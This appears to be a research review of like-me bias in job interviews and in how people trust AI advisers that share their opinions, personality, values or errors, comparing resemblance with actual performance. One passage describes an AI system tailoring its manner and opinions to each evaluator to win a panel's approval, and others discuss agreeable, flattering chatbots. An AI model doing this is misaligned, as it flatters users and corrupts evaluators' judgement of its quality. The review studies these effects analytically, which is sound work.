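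The order of judgements matters too. In the government agency's interviews, interviewers took notes, rated each quality separately (teamwork, judgement, composure and so on), and averaged the ratings to get a total. This makes it harder, though still possible, for interviewers to fit their ratings to a favourable overall impression. In the part of the interview about hypothetical dilemmas, they rated the answers only at the end, when they had already formed an impression. If two interviewers' totals differed by more than two points, they discussed the candidate and could then change their ratings.

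Levashina and colleagues also consider restricting small talk, because interviewers may form impressions before the first proper question. Only about 5% of the interviews they reviewed had such a rule. Rivera's interviewers, by contrast, usually began by looking through the applicant's CV for something they had in common, and one lawyer thought asking about law school was a bad way to start.

McCarthy and colleagues attribute their null result to the amount of job-related information that structured interviews produce. In their account, interviewers start from broad categories such as race and gender and rely on them less as they learn more about the individual. Their study can't confirm this because the agency held no unstructured interviews for comparison. The earlier studies don't fit the explanation neatly either. One found no effect of gender similarity in unstructured interviews with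 400 applicants to Irish banks, and the study of police officers found a medium effect of race in interviews that its researchers described as highly structured.

Rivera's three industries offer a rough comparison. Law firms relied on informal conversation, banks added some basic questions about finance, and consultancies set a business problem that took 20 to 30 minutes. Fit was the top criterion for 75% of the evaluators in law, 65% in banking and 40% in consulting. New consultants do the most teamwork and new lawyers the least, so if the social demands of the job explained the differences, fit would have mattered most in consulting and least in law. The industries differ in other ways, but evaluators probably relied less on fit when they had something else to go on. Even in consulting, fit often decided the outcome among candidates who had passed the business problem.

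There is good evidence that structure makes interviews more valid, but weaker evidence that it does so by reducing like-me bias. Better questions might account for much of the improvement. Huffcutt and Murphy note in *Structured interviews* that even in structured interviews, candidates often try to manage the impression they make, and that this works. They give the example of a technically excellent tax accountant who seems distant and loses the job to a livelier but less capable rival.

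### The case for fit

Employers have a serious defence of hiring for fit. Rivera's interviewees worked more than 65 hours a week and spent many of their evenings with colleagues. They thought that people who got on would enjoy the work more and therefore stay. Most of their new recruits left within four years, so the firms had reason to want people who would stay. Many interviewees also regarded the work as "not rocket science" and expected to teach whatever skills a recruit lacked. If they are right, a firm loses very little by choosing the more congenial of two capable people.

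Whether this defence succeeds depends on what employers mean by fit. Rivera cites management research finding that sharing an organisation's working values, such as a preference for collaboration, can improve employees' satisfaction, performance and retention. Her interviewees mostly matched people on leisure interests, and it isn't obvious that this brings the same benefits. Rivera suggests it might even have the opposite effect, because people devoted to demanding hobbies may be unhappy in a job that leaves no time for them.

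Enjoyment, retention and performance are also different outcomes, and fit could improve one without improving another. Rivera notes that cultural similarity can make it easier for team members to trust one another and communicate, but can also reduce their attention to the task and the quality of their decisions. She did not measure how the firms' recruits performed. Unstructured interviews provide indirect evidence, because a general sense of fit has the most influence in them and they predict performance poorly.

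An employer could reasonably give fit limited weight by specifying which values or working habits matter for the job, asking every applicant about them, and scoring the answers separately from ability. The firms in Rivera's study gave fit a separate place on the form but let each interviewer decide what it meant. Interviewers might then choose the colleague they would most enjoy, who isn't necessarily the one who would do most for the firm.

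### From applicants to AI systems

Someone who tries out an AI system by chatting with it for half an hour is conducting an unstructured interview. They choose the questions, often about things they already have views on, and form a general impression. Hiring research gives good reason to doubt that such impressions predict decision quality well. Fixed questions, anchored scales and separate ratings should improve evaluations of AI systems too. The equivalent of predictive validity is the correlation between evaluators' scores for a range of systems and the quality of those systems' later decisions.

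Evaluators of AI also have an advantage over employers because they can test a system on thousands of past cases with known outcomes, far too many to give a job applicant. When such cases exist, evaluators have little need to infer competence from a conversation. When experts disagree about the right decision, evaluators are closer to the position of Rivera's consultants, and resemblance can influence them more.

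The argument for fit is also different for AI systems. A system doesn't need to be good company on a work trip, and it doesn't resign because it dislikes its colleagues. But users may stop using a system they find unlikeable, which is a loss if its advice was good. As in hiring, shared values matter more than shared hobbies, because a system that makes decisions for someone has to weigh things up in a way that person can accept.

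The biggest difference is that developers can make an AI system resemble each person who judges it, with a different manner and even different opinions in every conversation. Job applicants can do this only to a small extent. Rivera's candidates could not reliably predict who would interview them, and faking a shared interest was risky because interviewers checked. A candidate also can't give conflicting accounts of themselves to interviewers who will compare notes.

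An AI system that adapts to each interviewer weakens one of the main protections of a structured interview. Suppose each of five interviewers adds half a point for a candidate who resembles them. A human candidate who resembles one of the five gains 0.1 points on the panel's average. An AI system that adapts to all five gains the full half point, and adding more interviewers doesn't reduce it. The interviewers might also take their agreement as a sign that the system is good, when each of them has in effect met a different candidate. A panel can dilute individual tastes only if all its members judge the same fixed version of the system.

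## How people respond to AI systems that resemble them

Since the 1990s, researchers have used synthetic voices, virtual drivers and, more recently, chatbots to test whether people trust a machine more when it resembles them.

In some of these studies, researchers controlled whether the system resembled the user, for example by randomly assigning a chatbot to agree or disagree with them. In others, they asked people how similar a system seemed, or calculated the similarity afterwards. The first kind of study gives better evidence of whether resemblance affects trust, because trust can also make a system seem similar.

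### Voices and faces

*Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995) reports an early test with 48 people and computers that had a dominant or submissive personality. A few cues were enough to create these personalities, and participants responded to them much as they would to people with similar personalities.

Nass and Lee (2001), in *Does computer-synthesized speech manifest personality?*, turned to voices. Extroverts and introverts visited a mock bookselling website, where an extroverted or introverted synthetic voice read out book reviews. BBC News put the number of listeners at 72. People whose personality matched the voice gave higher ratings to the voice, the reviews and the reviewer. Yet everyone heard the same five reviews, according to an earlier account by Nass and Lee (2000), in *Does computer-generated speech manifest personality?*

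Both kinds of listener heard both voices, so the preference can't be explained by one voice simply being nicer. A review is more useful from someone with similar tastes, and an extrovert may expect another extrovert to enjoy the same books. That would be a sensible reason for the preference if the voice were the reviewer's own, but it was obviously artificial, so it was no evidence of who had written the review.

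In *Trusting a Virtual Driver That Looks, Acts, and Thinks Like You*, Verberne, Ham and Midden (2015) assigned 111 people a virtual driver in a driving simulator. Some got a driver that had a face similar to theirs, mimicked them and shared their goals, while the rest got one that did not resemble them. People trusted the similar driver more before they had any experience of it, and perceived similarity accounted for this difference. They still trusted it more after they had experienced it.

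The effect of similarity on trust in the simulator is a little surprising, since actual similarity matters much less between people once they have met. A simulator session is short, though, and the experiment compared drivers by likeness rather than skill. It also combined a good reason for a passenger to trust a driver, shared goals, with a familiar-looking face, which has nothing to do with safe driving.

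### Shared opinions

Eder and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK. Each participant answered four questions about one of five topics, such as taxes on the rich or the use of animals in research, then discussed the topic for three to five minutes with OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against a motion on the topic and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

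Afterwards participants rated the model on five-point scales. The trust scale had three statements, including "The chatbot is reliable."

People trusted the model more when it shared their opinion. Trust rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of agreement (standardised coefficient 0.218). A rough calculation from the published regression puts the average trust rating at 3.7 among people who leaned one point towards the model's side and 3.1 among those who leaned one point the other way.

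People trusted the model more when it argued for their own side of a motion. The model's side was chosen at random, so prior trust in the model can't have produced the agreement. The effect appeared among both supporters and opponents of the motion, so better arguments on one side can't explain it either.

Perceived competence also rose with agreement (coefficient 0.19). Everyone talked to the same underlying model, but people who agreed with it rated it as more intelligent, capable and effective. This fits the idea that people treat agreement as a sign of good sense, but ratings of warmth and persuasiveness rose by similar amounts. If people were judging ability specifically, competence should arguably have risen more than warmth. The pattern looks more like a generally good impression that affected every answer.

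It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the shared opinion itself, because the experiment didn't separate agreement from approval. In one sample conversation, the agreeing model responds to the user with "Exactly!" and "I'm with you!", while in another the disagreeing model objects to nearly everything the user writes. A chatbot could share someone's opinion without expressing approval of each remark, or could be encouraging while disagreeing. This distinction matters for research on sycophancy.

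The effect is real but small. The participant's opinion, the model's position and the match between them together explained about 5% of the variation in trust.

### Shared personality

The same experiment found no such benefit from a shared personality. The coefficient for trust was −0.069, so people trusted a model with their own level of extroversion slightly less, if anything. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extrovert model about equally. Introverts trusted the introvert model less than extroverts did, the opposite of what similarity-attraction predicts.

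The instructions changed the model's behaviour. Another copy of GPT-5 identified the intended personality in 47 of 50 simulated conversations, and participants rated the extrovert model warmer (3.42 compared with 3.03). Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have struggled to keep a conversation going with a quiet partner, and that people may have come to regard outgoing chatbots as normal.

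Three experiments in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) seem to contradict this. In the first, 89 people chatted with two versions of GPT-4, one prompted to sound anxious and the other calm. People with more anxiety felt closer to the anxious version than people with less anxiety did, although participants as a whole clearly preferred the calm one. In the second, 97 people talked to an extrovert and an introvert version. Extroverts felt closer to the extrovert version than introverts did, but people's extroversion made no difference to how they felt about the introvert version.

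The third experiment came closest to personalisation. One hundred people filled in a questionnaire measuring the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each then talked with a version of GPT-4.1 that mirrored their scores and another that inverted them. People felt closer to the mirror version by 0.57 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, and 64% preferred it.

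Feeling close to a chatbot is different from trusting it, and none of the questionnaire's six statements was about reliability. Two were about whether the chatbot was similar to or different from the participant, so higher scores on these may show only that people had noticed the resemblance. Others were about whether participants had enjoyed the conversation and would chat again. The researchers had asked participants to judge whether they would get along with the chatbot if it were a real person, so there was no task on which it could perform well or badly.

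The mirror version also wrote many more positive messages and fewer negative ones than the inverse version, because of how the researchers built them. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable, so the inverse of a typical person is disagreeable. In another study with a similar questionnaire, participants' average agreeableness was 4.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, which becomes 1.98 when inverted. People might therefore prefer the mirror version because it is like them or because it is pleasant.

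Castiello and colleagues found that more agreeable and more extroverted people more strongly preferred the chatbot that mirrored their personality. This supports the second explanation, that people prefer pleasant chatbots, because these people's mirror versions would have been especially friendly. If only resemblance mattered, disagreeable people should have liked a disagreeable chatbot just as much. People with more pronounced personalities also more strongly preferred their mirror version. Resemblance could explain this, but so could pleasantness if most of these people had pronounced traits that were likeable.

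In the other study, *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025), researchers at Northeastern University in the US asked 150 people to plan a day trip to New York with a version of GPT-4o. The chatbot expressed all of the Big Five traits weakly for a third of the participants, moderately for a third and strongly for a third, with emotional stability in place of neuroticism. The researchers calculated how similar each participant's personality was to the chatbot's, from 0 for opposite extremes to 1 for identical personalities, rather than designing chatbots to match participants.

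This likeness score had a correlation of 0.29 with trust. But the moderate chatbot was closest to nearly everyone, because most people have middling scores on most traits. A person with the sample's average personality would have a likeness of 0.80 with the moderate chatbot, 0.62 with the strong one and 0.34 with the weak one. Trust followed the same order, at 5.79, 5.52 and 5.30 out of 7. People may have trusted the moderate chatbot because it resembled them, or because they found the weak one flat and the strong one over-eager. ("Nobody likes a try-hard," as Desai put it.)

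Comparing people who used the same chatbot can separate the effect of likeness from the effect of the chatbot version. When Rahman and Desai controlled for version, likeness explained only a further 2.5% of the variation in trust, and this result was statistically significant by the usual threshold in one test but not in another. This is weak support for the headline of the university's own account in Northeastern Global News, *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits*.

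These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The clearest positive result is for a sense of closeness, and much of that may be because the mirror version was more pleasant. The clearest result on trust is negative. Earlier work is consistent with this. Of the studies that Rahman and Desai review, one found that most users disliked disagreeable chatbots whatever their own personality, another found no significant benefit from matching a health assistant's personality to the user's, and a third found that people tended to favour an on-screen character whose personality complemented their own.

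The results for extroversion are inconsistent. In Castiello and colleagues' study, extroverts felt closer to an extrovert chatbot than introverts did, while in Eder's, the two groups differed only in how close they felt to the introvert chatbot. The settings may explain this, since one was a friendly chat and the other a debate, where a quiet partner leaves more of the work to the user. Chance could also explain it, because the interaction in Castiello and colleagues' second experiment was only just significant, in a sample a tenth the size of Eder's. Neither result resembles Nass and Lee's finding for voices, where extroverts and introverts each preferred the voice that matched their own personality.

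### Shared values

Values are more likely than personality to matter for trust, because they affect what a system recommends. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, asked 89 people to imagine rescuing a hostage from a building. A questionnaire measured how each person ranked ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Five artificial agents then gave each person advice, the first appealing to the person's top two values, the second to the next two, and so on.

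All five agents gave the same factual content, reporting traces of gunpowder and recommending protective gear, but they differed in what they added. For example, an agent that promoted security and self-direction advised handing the kidnapper to the police and left the choice of equipment to the user.

The assignment failed because participants thought the second agent shared their values more than the first did, even though it appealed to values they had ranked lower. The researchers suspect the setting was partly responsible, since someone who cares most about achievement in life may care more about security during a hostage rescue. They therefore dropped the assigned ranking and looked at how similar each agent seemed to participants.

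Perceived similarity had a rank correlation of 0.46 with trust and explained about 31% of the variation in it. More than 72% of participants chose to take in the agent they had rated highest on similarity and trust. These associations are much stronger than anything Eder and colleagues found, but they are weaker evidence of cause and effect. As in the nuclear waste studies, the same people rated both similarity and trust. The analysis also pooled 436 ratings from 89 people, so participants who gave high marks to everything would have strengthened the correlation. Choosing an agent did require participants to make a decision rather than just give a rating, but the choice was hypothetical.

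In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) used a task in which values changed the advice itself. Students at the University of Michigan played a soldier searching 40 sites for gunmen. At each site, an automated adviser recommended either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first. Sending the robot protected the soldier's health but took about 15 seconds, so the best choice depended on how much the player valued health relative to time.

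Each student played with three versions of the adviser. The first assumed that the student shared its priorities. The second learned the student's priorities from their choices but still based its recommendations on its own. The third learned the student's priorities and adopted them. Students rated their trust in the adviser after every site, and the ratings are reported here on a scale from 0 to 1.

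| | Fixed priorities | Learned but not adopted | Learned and adopted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experiment 1 (30 students): trust | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Experiment 2 (24 students): trust | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |

In the first experiment, the researchers gave the adviser a good estimate of students' priorities, based on earlier players, who mostly put health first. With that starting point, personalisation made no difference to trust, and students even reported less willingness to rely on the adaptive version than on the fixed one, perhaps because it was harder to predict. In the second experiment, the adviser started without such an estimate, and personalisation raised trust a lot.

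Students may therefore not have needed an adviser that resembled them individually. In the first experiment, they trusted an adviser with typical priorities about as much as students in the second trusted the personalised one, though the two groups were different people. Whether a typical adviser is enough probably depends on how much users agree. Nearly everyone at one university may put health first, but a city's patients or voters will not share one set of priorities.

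The students didn't record a first answer, so the seven extra recommendations they followed in the second experiment may show agreement rather than reliance.

Bhat and Shi also scored each team on its remaining health and time, weighted by the importance the student had given to each, which is a fair standard for a decision that depends on priorities. In the second experiment, students thought they had performed better with the adaptive adviser, but the differences between the actual scores (45.9, 49.1 and 51.6) were not statistically significant. With only 24 students, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement, so it doesn't show that the extra trust was unearned.

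The importance of shared values may also depend on the stakes. In simulations, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) found that shared values mattered for trust when the task was risky overall. One plausible reason is that an adviser who cares about health and an adviser who cares about time would both recommend against using the armoured robot in a safe town, and would disagree only in a dangerous one.

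### Influence on decisions

Most of these results are based on ratings. Eder and colleagues also measured participants' opinions again after the conversation. Participants thought the model was more persuasive when it agreed with them, but they changed their opinions more when it disagreed.

Based on the published regression, people who started one point away from neutral moved about 0.35 points towards a model that disagreed with them and about 0.05 points towards one that agreed.

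Statistical drift may explain some or all of the gap. Four questions measure an opinion imprecisely, so people with strong first answers tend to give slightly milder ones the second time, even if nothing has happened in between. If this drift was 0.15 points and every model moved people 0.2 points towards its own side, people would move 0.35 points towards a model that disagreed with them and 0.05 points towards one that agreed, which matches the data. The experiment had no group that answered twice without a conversation, so it can't separate drift from persuasion. It does show that even the models people trusted less changed people's minds.

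*How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied decisions directly, using dilemmas about who should receive a kidney, which, like triage, have no agreed right answer. Some participants received no advice, and others received recommendations from an AI whose ethical values were similar or dissimilar to theirs. The dissimilar AI affected decisions more overall, but when participants disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to switch if its values were similar to their own.

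Both results can be true because a dissimilar AI disagrees with people more often. Suppose it disagrees with them on 50 out of 100 dilemmas and they change their decisions in 20% of those cases, while a similar AI disagrees on 15 and they change their decisions in 40%. The dissimilar AI then changes ten decisions and the similar AI changes six.

Narayanan and colleagues attribute the higher rate of switching to the values evident in the similar AI's recommendations, since participants' belief that the AI was similar did not explain it. Another possible explanation is that an AI that weighs patients' claims almost as a participant does will disagree mainly about close calls, where the participant has only a slight preference and is easily persuaded to change it. A fair test would compare switching rates on the same dilemmas, or on dilemmas about which participants feel equally sure.

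A chatbot that people enjoy talking to may not influence their decisions much. Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and Hao (2026) found that people relied more on an AI when they thought it was intellectually capable, but thinking it was socially capable did not predict greater reliance. This suggests that resemblance affects reliance mainly when it makes a system seem intellectually capable, as shared opinions did in Eder's experiment.

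The table below compares the main studies by how the resemblance arose, what happened to the quality of the advice, and what the researchers measured.

| Study | Resemblance | Quality of advice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nass and Lee | Voice; assigned | Same reviews | Ratings |
| Verberne and colleagues | Face, mimicry and goals; assigned | Not varied as a separate factor | Trust before and after experience |
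| Eder and colleagues | Opinion and extroversion; assigned | Same model, no right answer | Ratings and opinion change |
| Castiello and colleagues | Personality; assigned | No task | Ratings of closeness |
| Rahman and Desai | Personality; calculated afterwards | Same model and task, plans not graded | Ratings |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | Values; perceived, after assignment failed | Same facts | Ratings and hypothetical choice |
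| Bhat and Shi | Values; assigned through adaptation | Varied with values, team scores measured | Ratings and choices |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Values; assigned | No agreed right answer | Choices |

None of these studies compared a similar system with a dissimilar one that was known to decide better. Keeping the advice equally good is a sensible way to isolate the effect of resemblance, but it can't show how much quality people would give up for a system that resembles them. This method also can't be used to study resemblance in errors, because a system's errors are part of its performance.

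## Experiments that set resemblance against performance

An experiment must vary resemblance and performance separately to show how much performance people will give up for an adviser who resembles them. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) did this with advisers who shared or opposed the participants' politics, a resemblance that was useless for the task of sorting shapes.

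### Shared politics and sorting shapes

Participants tried to learn which coloured shapes were "blaps". There was no rule to find, so they were right only about half the time and needed help. After each guess, they saw an answer from one of four advisers, who they thought were earlier participants, and then learned who had been right. Between shapes, they responded to political statements and saw the same adviser's responses.

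The advisers were really computer programs. Two agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on only 20%. In each pair, one adviser classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%. After seeing each adviser classify 20 shapes, participants sorted another 120 without feedback. For each shape, they made a guess, chose which of two advisers to hear from, and could then change their answer. The researchers had told them that their bonus depended on their performance.

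Marks and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 97 and 101 people in the main stage. The table gives the results of both runs. "Switched" is the share of conflict cases in which participants changed their answer.

| Adviser | Share of consultations | Rated competence (0–100) | Switched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Similar politics, 80% right | 33%, 33% | 75, 72 | 62%, 58% |
| Similar politics, 50% right | 30%, 27% | 69, 67 | 57%, 45% |
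| Different politics, 80% right | 24%, 23% | 63, 62 | 58%, 52% |
| Different politics, 50% right | 13%, 18% | 56, 58 | 42%, 41% |

In the first run, participants more often consulted the like-minded adviser, who was right half the time, than the accurate adviser with different politics. The difference in the second run was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that participants did not prefer the accurate adviser to the like-minded one, although they expected to earn more by being right.

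They also rated the like-minded but inaccurate adviser as more competent at sorting shapes than the more accurate one, and this difference was significant both times. They made this mistake even though, unlike the students in Byrne's experiments, they had seen evidence of the advisers' performance.

Accuracy mattered more once participants had heard the advice. In the first run, they switched to the accurate adviser with different politics about as often as to the inaccurate one who shared their politics. In the second, they switched to the accurate adviser somewhat more often. Resemblance therefore did most of its harm when people were choosing whom to ask, because it could keep them from consulting the better adviser.

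The design probably exaggerates the importance of resemblance. Participants could continue to the main stage only if they correctly identified the more similar adviser in at least 11 of 12 comparisons, which ruled out more than a third of them. They faced no such test on the advisers' accuracy, so some of those who continued may not have noticed which advisers were good at the task.

The advisers also differed twice as much in resemblance as in accuracy. It is easy to tell an adviser who agrees 16 times out of 20 from one who agrees 4 times, but harder to tell one who is right 16 times from one who is right 10 times, especially with four advisers to remember. But the same imbalance may well exist in everyday life, since people can often detect an adviser's politics in a few minutes and may need months to learn how often the adviser is right.

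### Machines that make human mistakes

In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi tested resemblance in errors, and their participants knew the advice came from a machine. The three tasks were to judge from a photograph whether someone was over 21, to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, and to predict whether someone on a speed date wanted to see their partner again. The researchers first had 305 people judge 50 cases from one of these tasks, and so identified the cases people usually get wrong.

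They then made decision aids by taking the correct answers and reversing some of them. Human-like aids were wrong only on the cases people found hardest, reverse aids only on the cases people found easiest, and a third kind on random cases. The three kinds were equally accurate. One set of aids matched the accuracy of a majority vote of the people who had judged the cases, which was between 60% and 76% depending on the task. The other set was 84% accurate.

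Each of the 596 people in the main experiment used one aid for 50 cases, answering before and after seeing its advice. They learned the correct answer after each of the first 25 cases. For the other 25, they got no feedback but gained ten cents for every right answer and lost ten cents for every wrong one.

When the aid disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 43% of the time if its errors were human-like, 31% if they were random, and 26% if they reversed the human pattern.

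However, people had far fewer chances to switch with human-like aids, because these contradicted their first answers in only 26% of cases, compared with 57% for reverse aids. Overall, people switched to the advice in 11% of cases with a human-like aid and 15% with a reverse aid. Reverse aids also improved people's accuracy slightly more, though this difference was barely significant.

The aids' actual accuracy affected people's estimates of accuracy more than twice as much as error similarity did. People estimated that the 84% aids were 14.5 points more accurate than the other aids, close to the true average difference of about 17 points. They estimated that human-like aids were about 6 points more accurate than reverse aids, though the two were equally accurate.

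The two effects were closer in people's behaviour. Higher accuracy raised acceptance of opposing advice by 18 points. In the same analysis, human-like errors raised it by 15 points compared with reverse errors. Error similarity had a larger effect than accuracy on how predictable people found an aid, at about 0.6 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.2.

These participants knew more about their aid's performance than most people know about the performance of the AI systems they use. They dealt with a single aid, saw it marked 25 times, and then learned its overall score from the researchers.

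### The difficulty of the cases

Adding up the coefficients in the regression that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues published shows how often people accepted right and wrong advice in conflict cases.

| Errors of the aid | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human-like | 34% | 47% | 13 points |
| Random | 21% | 37% | 16 points |
| Reverse | 12% | 36% | 23 points |

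People accepted wrong advice from human-like aids almost three times as often as from reverse aids. The difficulty of the cases could explain much of this difference, so it doesn't by itself show that resemblance makes people less critical.

When there are only two possible answers, anyone who disagrees with wrong advice must be right. A human-like aid is wrong only on hard cases, so anyone it misleads had first got a hard case right, perhaps by guessing, and may not have been confident enough to resist the advice. A reverse aid makes its mistakes on cases that nearly everyone finds easy. If it judges a grey-haired man to be under 21, few people will defer to it, whatever they thought of it before.

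Difficulty may also explain the smaller difference for right advice. When a human-like aid corrects someone, it is usually on a case that most people get right, so the person may have slipped and will readily accept the correction. A reverse aid also corrects people on the hardest cases, where they have made the same mistake as most people and may feel sure of their answer.

The researchers' statistical models allow for some cases prompting more switching than others, but the problem remains because on the same hard case the human-like aid contradicts the people who were right and the reverse aid contradicts the people who were wrong. A cleaner comparison would use only cases on which both aids give the same answer. Each aid is 84% accurate, so it is wrong on 8 of the 50 cases. The human-like aid is wrong on the 8 hardest and the reverse aid on the 8 easiest, so both are right on the other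 34. If people switched more readily to the human-like aid on those 34, it would have to be because of what they had learned about it from other cases.

The difficulty of the cases might also affect the ratings. People without feedback will notice when a reverse aid gets an easy case wrong, but they will often miss a human-like aid's mistakes because they have made the same ones. An aid that shares its user's errors can therefore seem more accurate than it is, even if the user has no special liking for it.

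It is also unclear how much these results show about resemblance between an aid and its user. The human-like aids copied the errors of typical people rather than those of the person using them, so a participant with unusual weaknesses got an aid with different ones. Part of the effect may also come from people penalizing aids for strange mistakes. Participants did not rate human-like aids as statistically significantly more useful or accurate than aids with random errors, but they rated reverse aids lower. In switching, however, human-like aids were clearly ahead of random ones, and reverse aids were not significantly behind the random ones.

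### Warmth, competence and shared goals

Later work with chatbots has measured trust ratings more often than reliance. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) prompted Google's Gemini 2.0 to show low, medium or high warmth and competence. Fifty-eight people talked to all nine combinations, on subjects ranging from biology to relationships. Going from low to high competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by only 0.6.

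The result suggests that a likeable manner is a poor substitute for apparent ability, although warmth isn't the same as resemblance. However, almost all of the effect of competence came from the step between low and medium, which added 2.0 points, while the step from medium to high added 0.3. People strongly distrusted a chatbot that seemed incapable but hardly distinguished a good one from a very good one, so manner could matter more when someone is choosing between two capable systems.

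Competence also made the chatbot seem more similar to the participant, by 0.8 points, while warmth did so by 1.0. Marks and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind. Their participants rated the accurate like-minded adviser as slightly more similar to them than the inaccurate one. People may sometimes call an adviser similar partly because it performs well.

A generally human appearance seems to have little effect. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared panels of AI advisers with and without a human-like presentation and found no significant difference in how much people relied on the advice or how accurate their decisions were.

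Delegation is a more demanding test of trust. Lee (2024) studied it with a simplified triage task in *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*. Each of 132 participants played a doctor and chose 13 of 20 patients to treat. Lee told them to earn as many points as possible while keeping a required balance between two kinds of points. They could then keep their choice or hand the decision to a collaborator, which Lee described to some participants as a person and to others as a machine.

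Of the 66 people whose collaborator pursued both goals, 39 delegated, while none of the other 66 did. The collaborator that shared both goals also offered the best possible solution. The other ignored the required balance, and the clinic would have lost some or all of its clients if participants had accepted its solution. Someone who cared only about decision quality would also have chosen the first collaborator over the second, so the experiment can't show whether the large difference in delegation came from shared goals or better decisions.

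About a third of the participants replaced the shared goals with their own, mostly giving priority to the sickest patients, which the instructions had not asked for. Some people presumably rejected the "aligned" collaborator because its priorities differed from theirs.

### What people say and what they do

An AI system's performance usually matters a lot to people when researchers describe it and ask them to choose. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of medical visits with randomly varied features and chose one from each pair.

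| Feature of the visit | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---:|
| AI better than a specialist, rather than worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI about as good as a specialist, rather than worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner, rather than worse | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | +18.4 points |
| Training data representative of the US population, rather than no information | +11.9 points |
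| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | +7.8 points |

Performance had the largest effect, but it also varied over a very wide range. Going from as good as a specialist to better than a specialist added only 7.7 points, less than regulatory approval did. In another survey experiment, *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, approval multiplied the odds of a stronger intention to use an AI device by 1.73, and high performance multiplied them by 1.59. These estimates are too uncertain to show which factor mattered more. The results don't establish that accuracy outweighs everything else, even in hypothetical choices.

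Neither result compares performance with resemblance, because the options did not differ in how much the AI resembled the patient. Bracic and colleagues also presented performance as a fact. They point out that patients rarely receive such information and probably can't judge medical performance themselves, so their trust in clinicians depends on things like perceived empathy and communication.

People may also misjudge what affects their own trust. In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) asked 208 people what they would consider when deciding whether someone was an expert. People did not rate an expert's politics as highly relevant. The researchers then gave 1,776 others a biography of a writer with a best-selling book on abortion. The writer had either a medical degree and long research experience or an engineering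 degree and much less experience, and was pro-choice, pro-life or stated no position.

On a seven-point scale, people gave the less qualified author who shared their view an average trust rating of 5.05, and the well-qualified author who opposed it 4.01. When they didn't know the author's view, better qualifications raised trust by 0.94 points. The researchers' analysis suggests that qualifications mattered equally whatever the author's view. If so, people trusted an author who agreed with them about 2 points more than one who disagreed, roughly twice the effect of qualifications. People also thought the author's academic background was more relevant when the author agreed with them.

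This is the clearest contrast between what people say matters and what affects their judgement, but the two groups were different people, the experts were human, and few topics divide Americans as deeply as abortion. Qualifications are also only a clue to performance, and readers saw no record of whether the author had been right or wrong.

Even people who want accurate advice may fail to use it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), an analysis of ten datasets, found that people are unlikely to change their minds when correct AI advice contradicts them. When someone who had already committed to an answer disagreed with the AI, accuracy was higher if a second person, judging independently, settled the disagreement.

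Feedback strongly affects whether people follow the assistant that performs better. Jones and colleagues report that across their four experiments, people who learned the correct answers followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a good record gave an assistant no advantage when people couldn't see it. The gap was smaller in their first experiment, where students felt unsure about the last question.

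People don't always choose the adviser who recommends what they favour. When Park and colleagues asked people which chatbot they would consult about everyday dilemmas, 40% of choices went to the one that reasoned from the user's values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. About 31% went to the one that matched both the user's values and decision. For new tasks, preferences shifted towards the chatbot that matched both. People may want an adviser to understand their priorities and still welcome an argument for the other side. Because there were no right answers, the study can't show whether people would give up accuracy for such advice.

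### Comparing the effects

The next table compares the effects of resemblance and performance within each study that varied them separately. The ratio is the effect of resemblance divided by the effect of performance, so a figure above 1 means resemblance mattered more. The figures for Marks and colleagues are calculated from the rounded averages for the four advisers, and the effect on consultations is the difference between the shares of each pair.

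| Study and outcome | Resemblance | Performance | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marks, first run: consultations | 26 points | 14 points | 1.9 |
| Marks, second run: consultations | 19 points | 11 points | 1.7 |
| Marks, first run: rated competence | 12.5 points | 6.5 points | 1.9 |
| Marks, second run: rated competence | 9.5 points | 4.5 points | 2.1 |
| Marks, first run: switching | 9.5 points | 10.5 points | 0.9 |
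| Marks, second run: switching | 5 points | 12 points | 0.4 |
| Grgić-Hlača: estimated accuracy | 6 points | 14.5 points | 0.4 |
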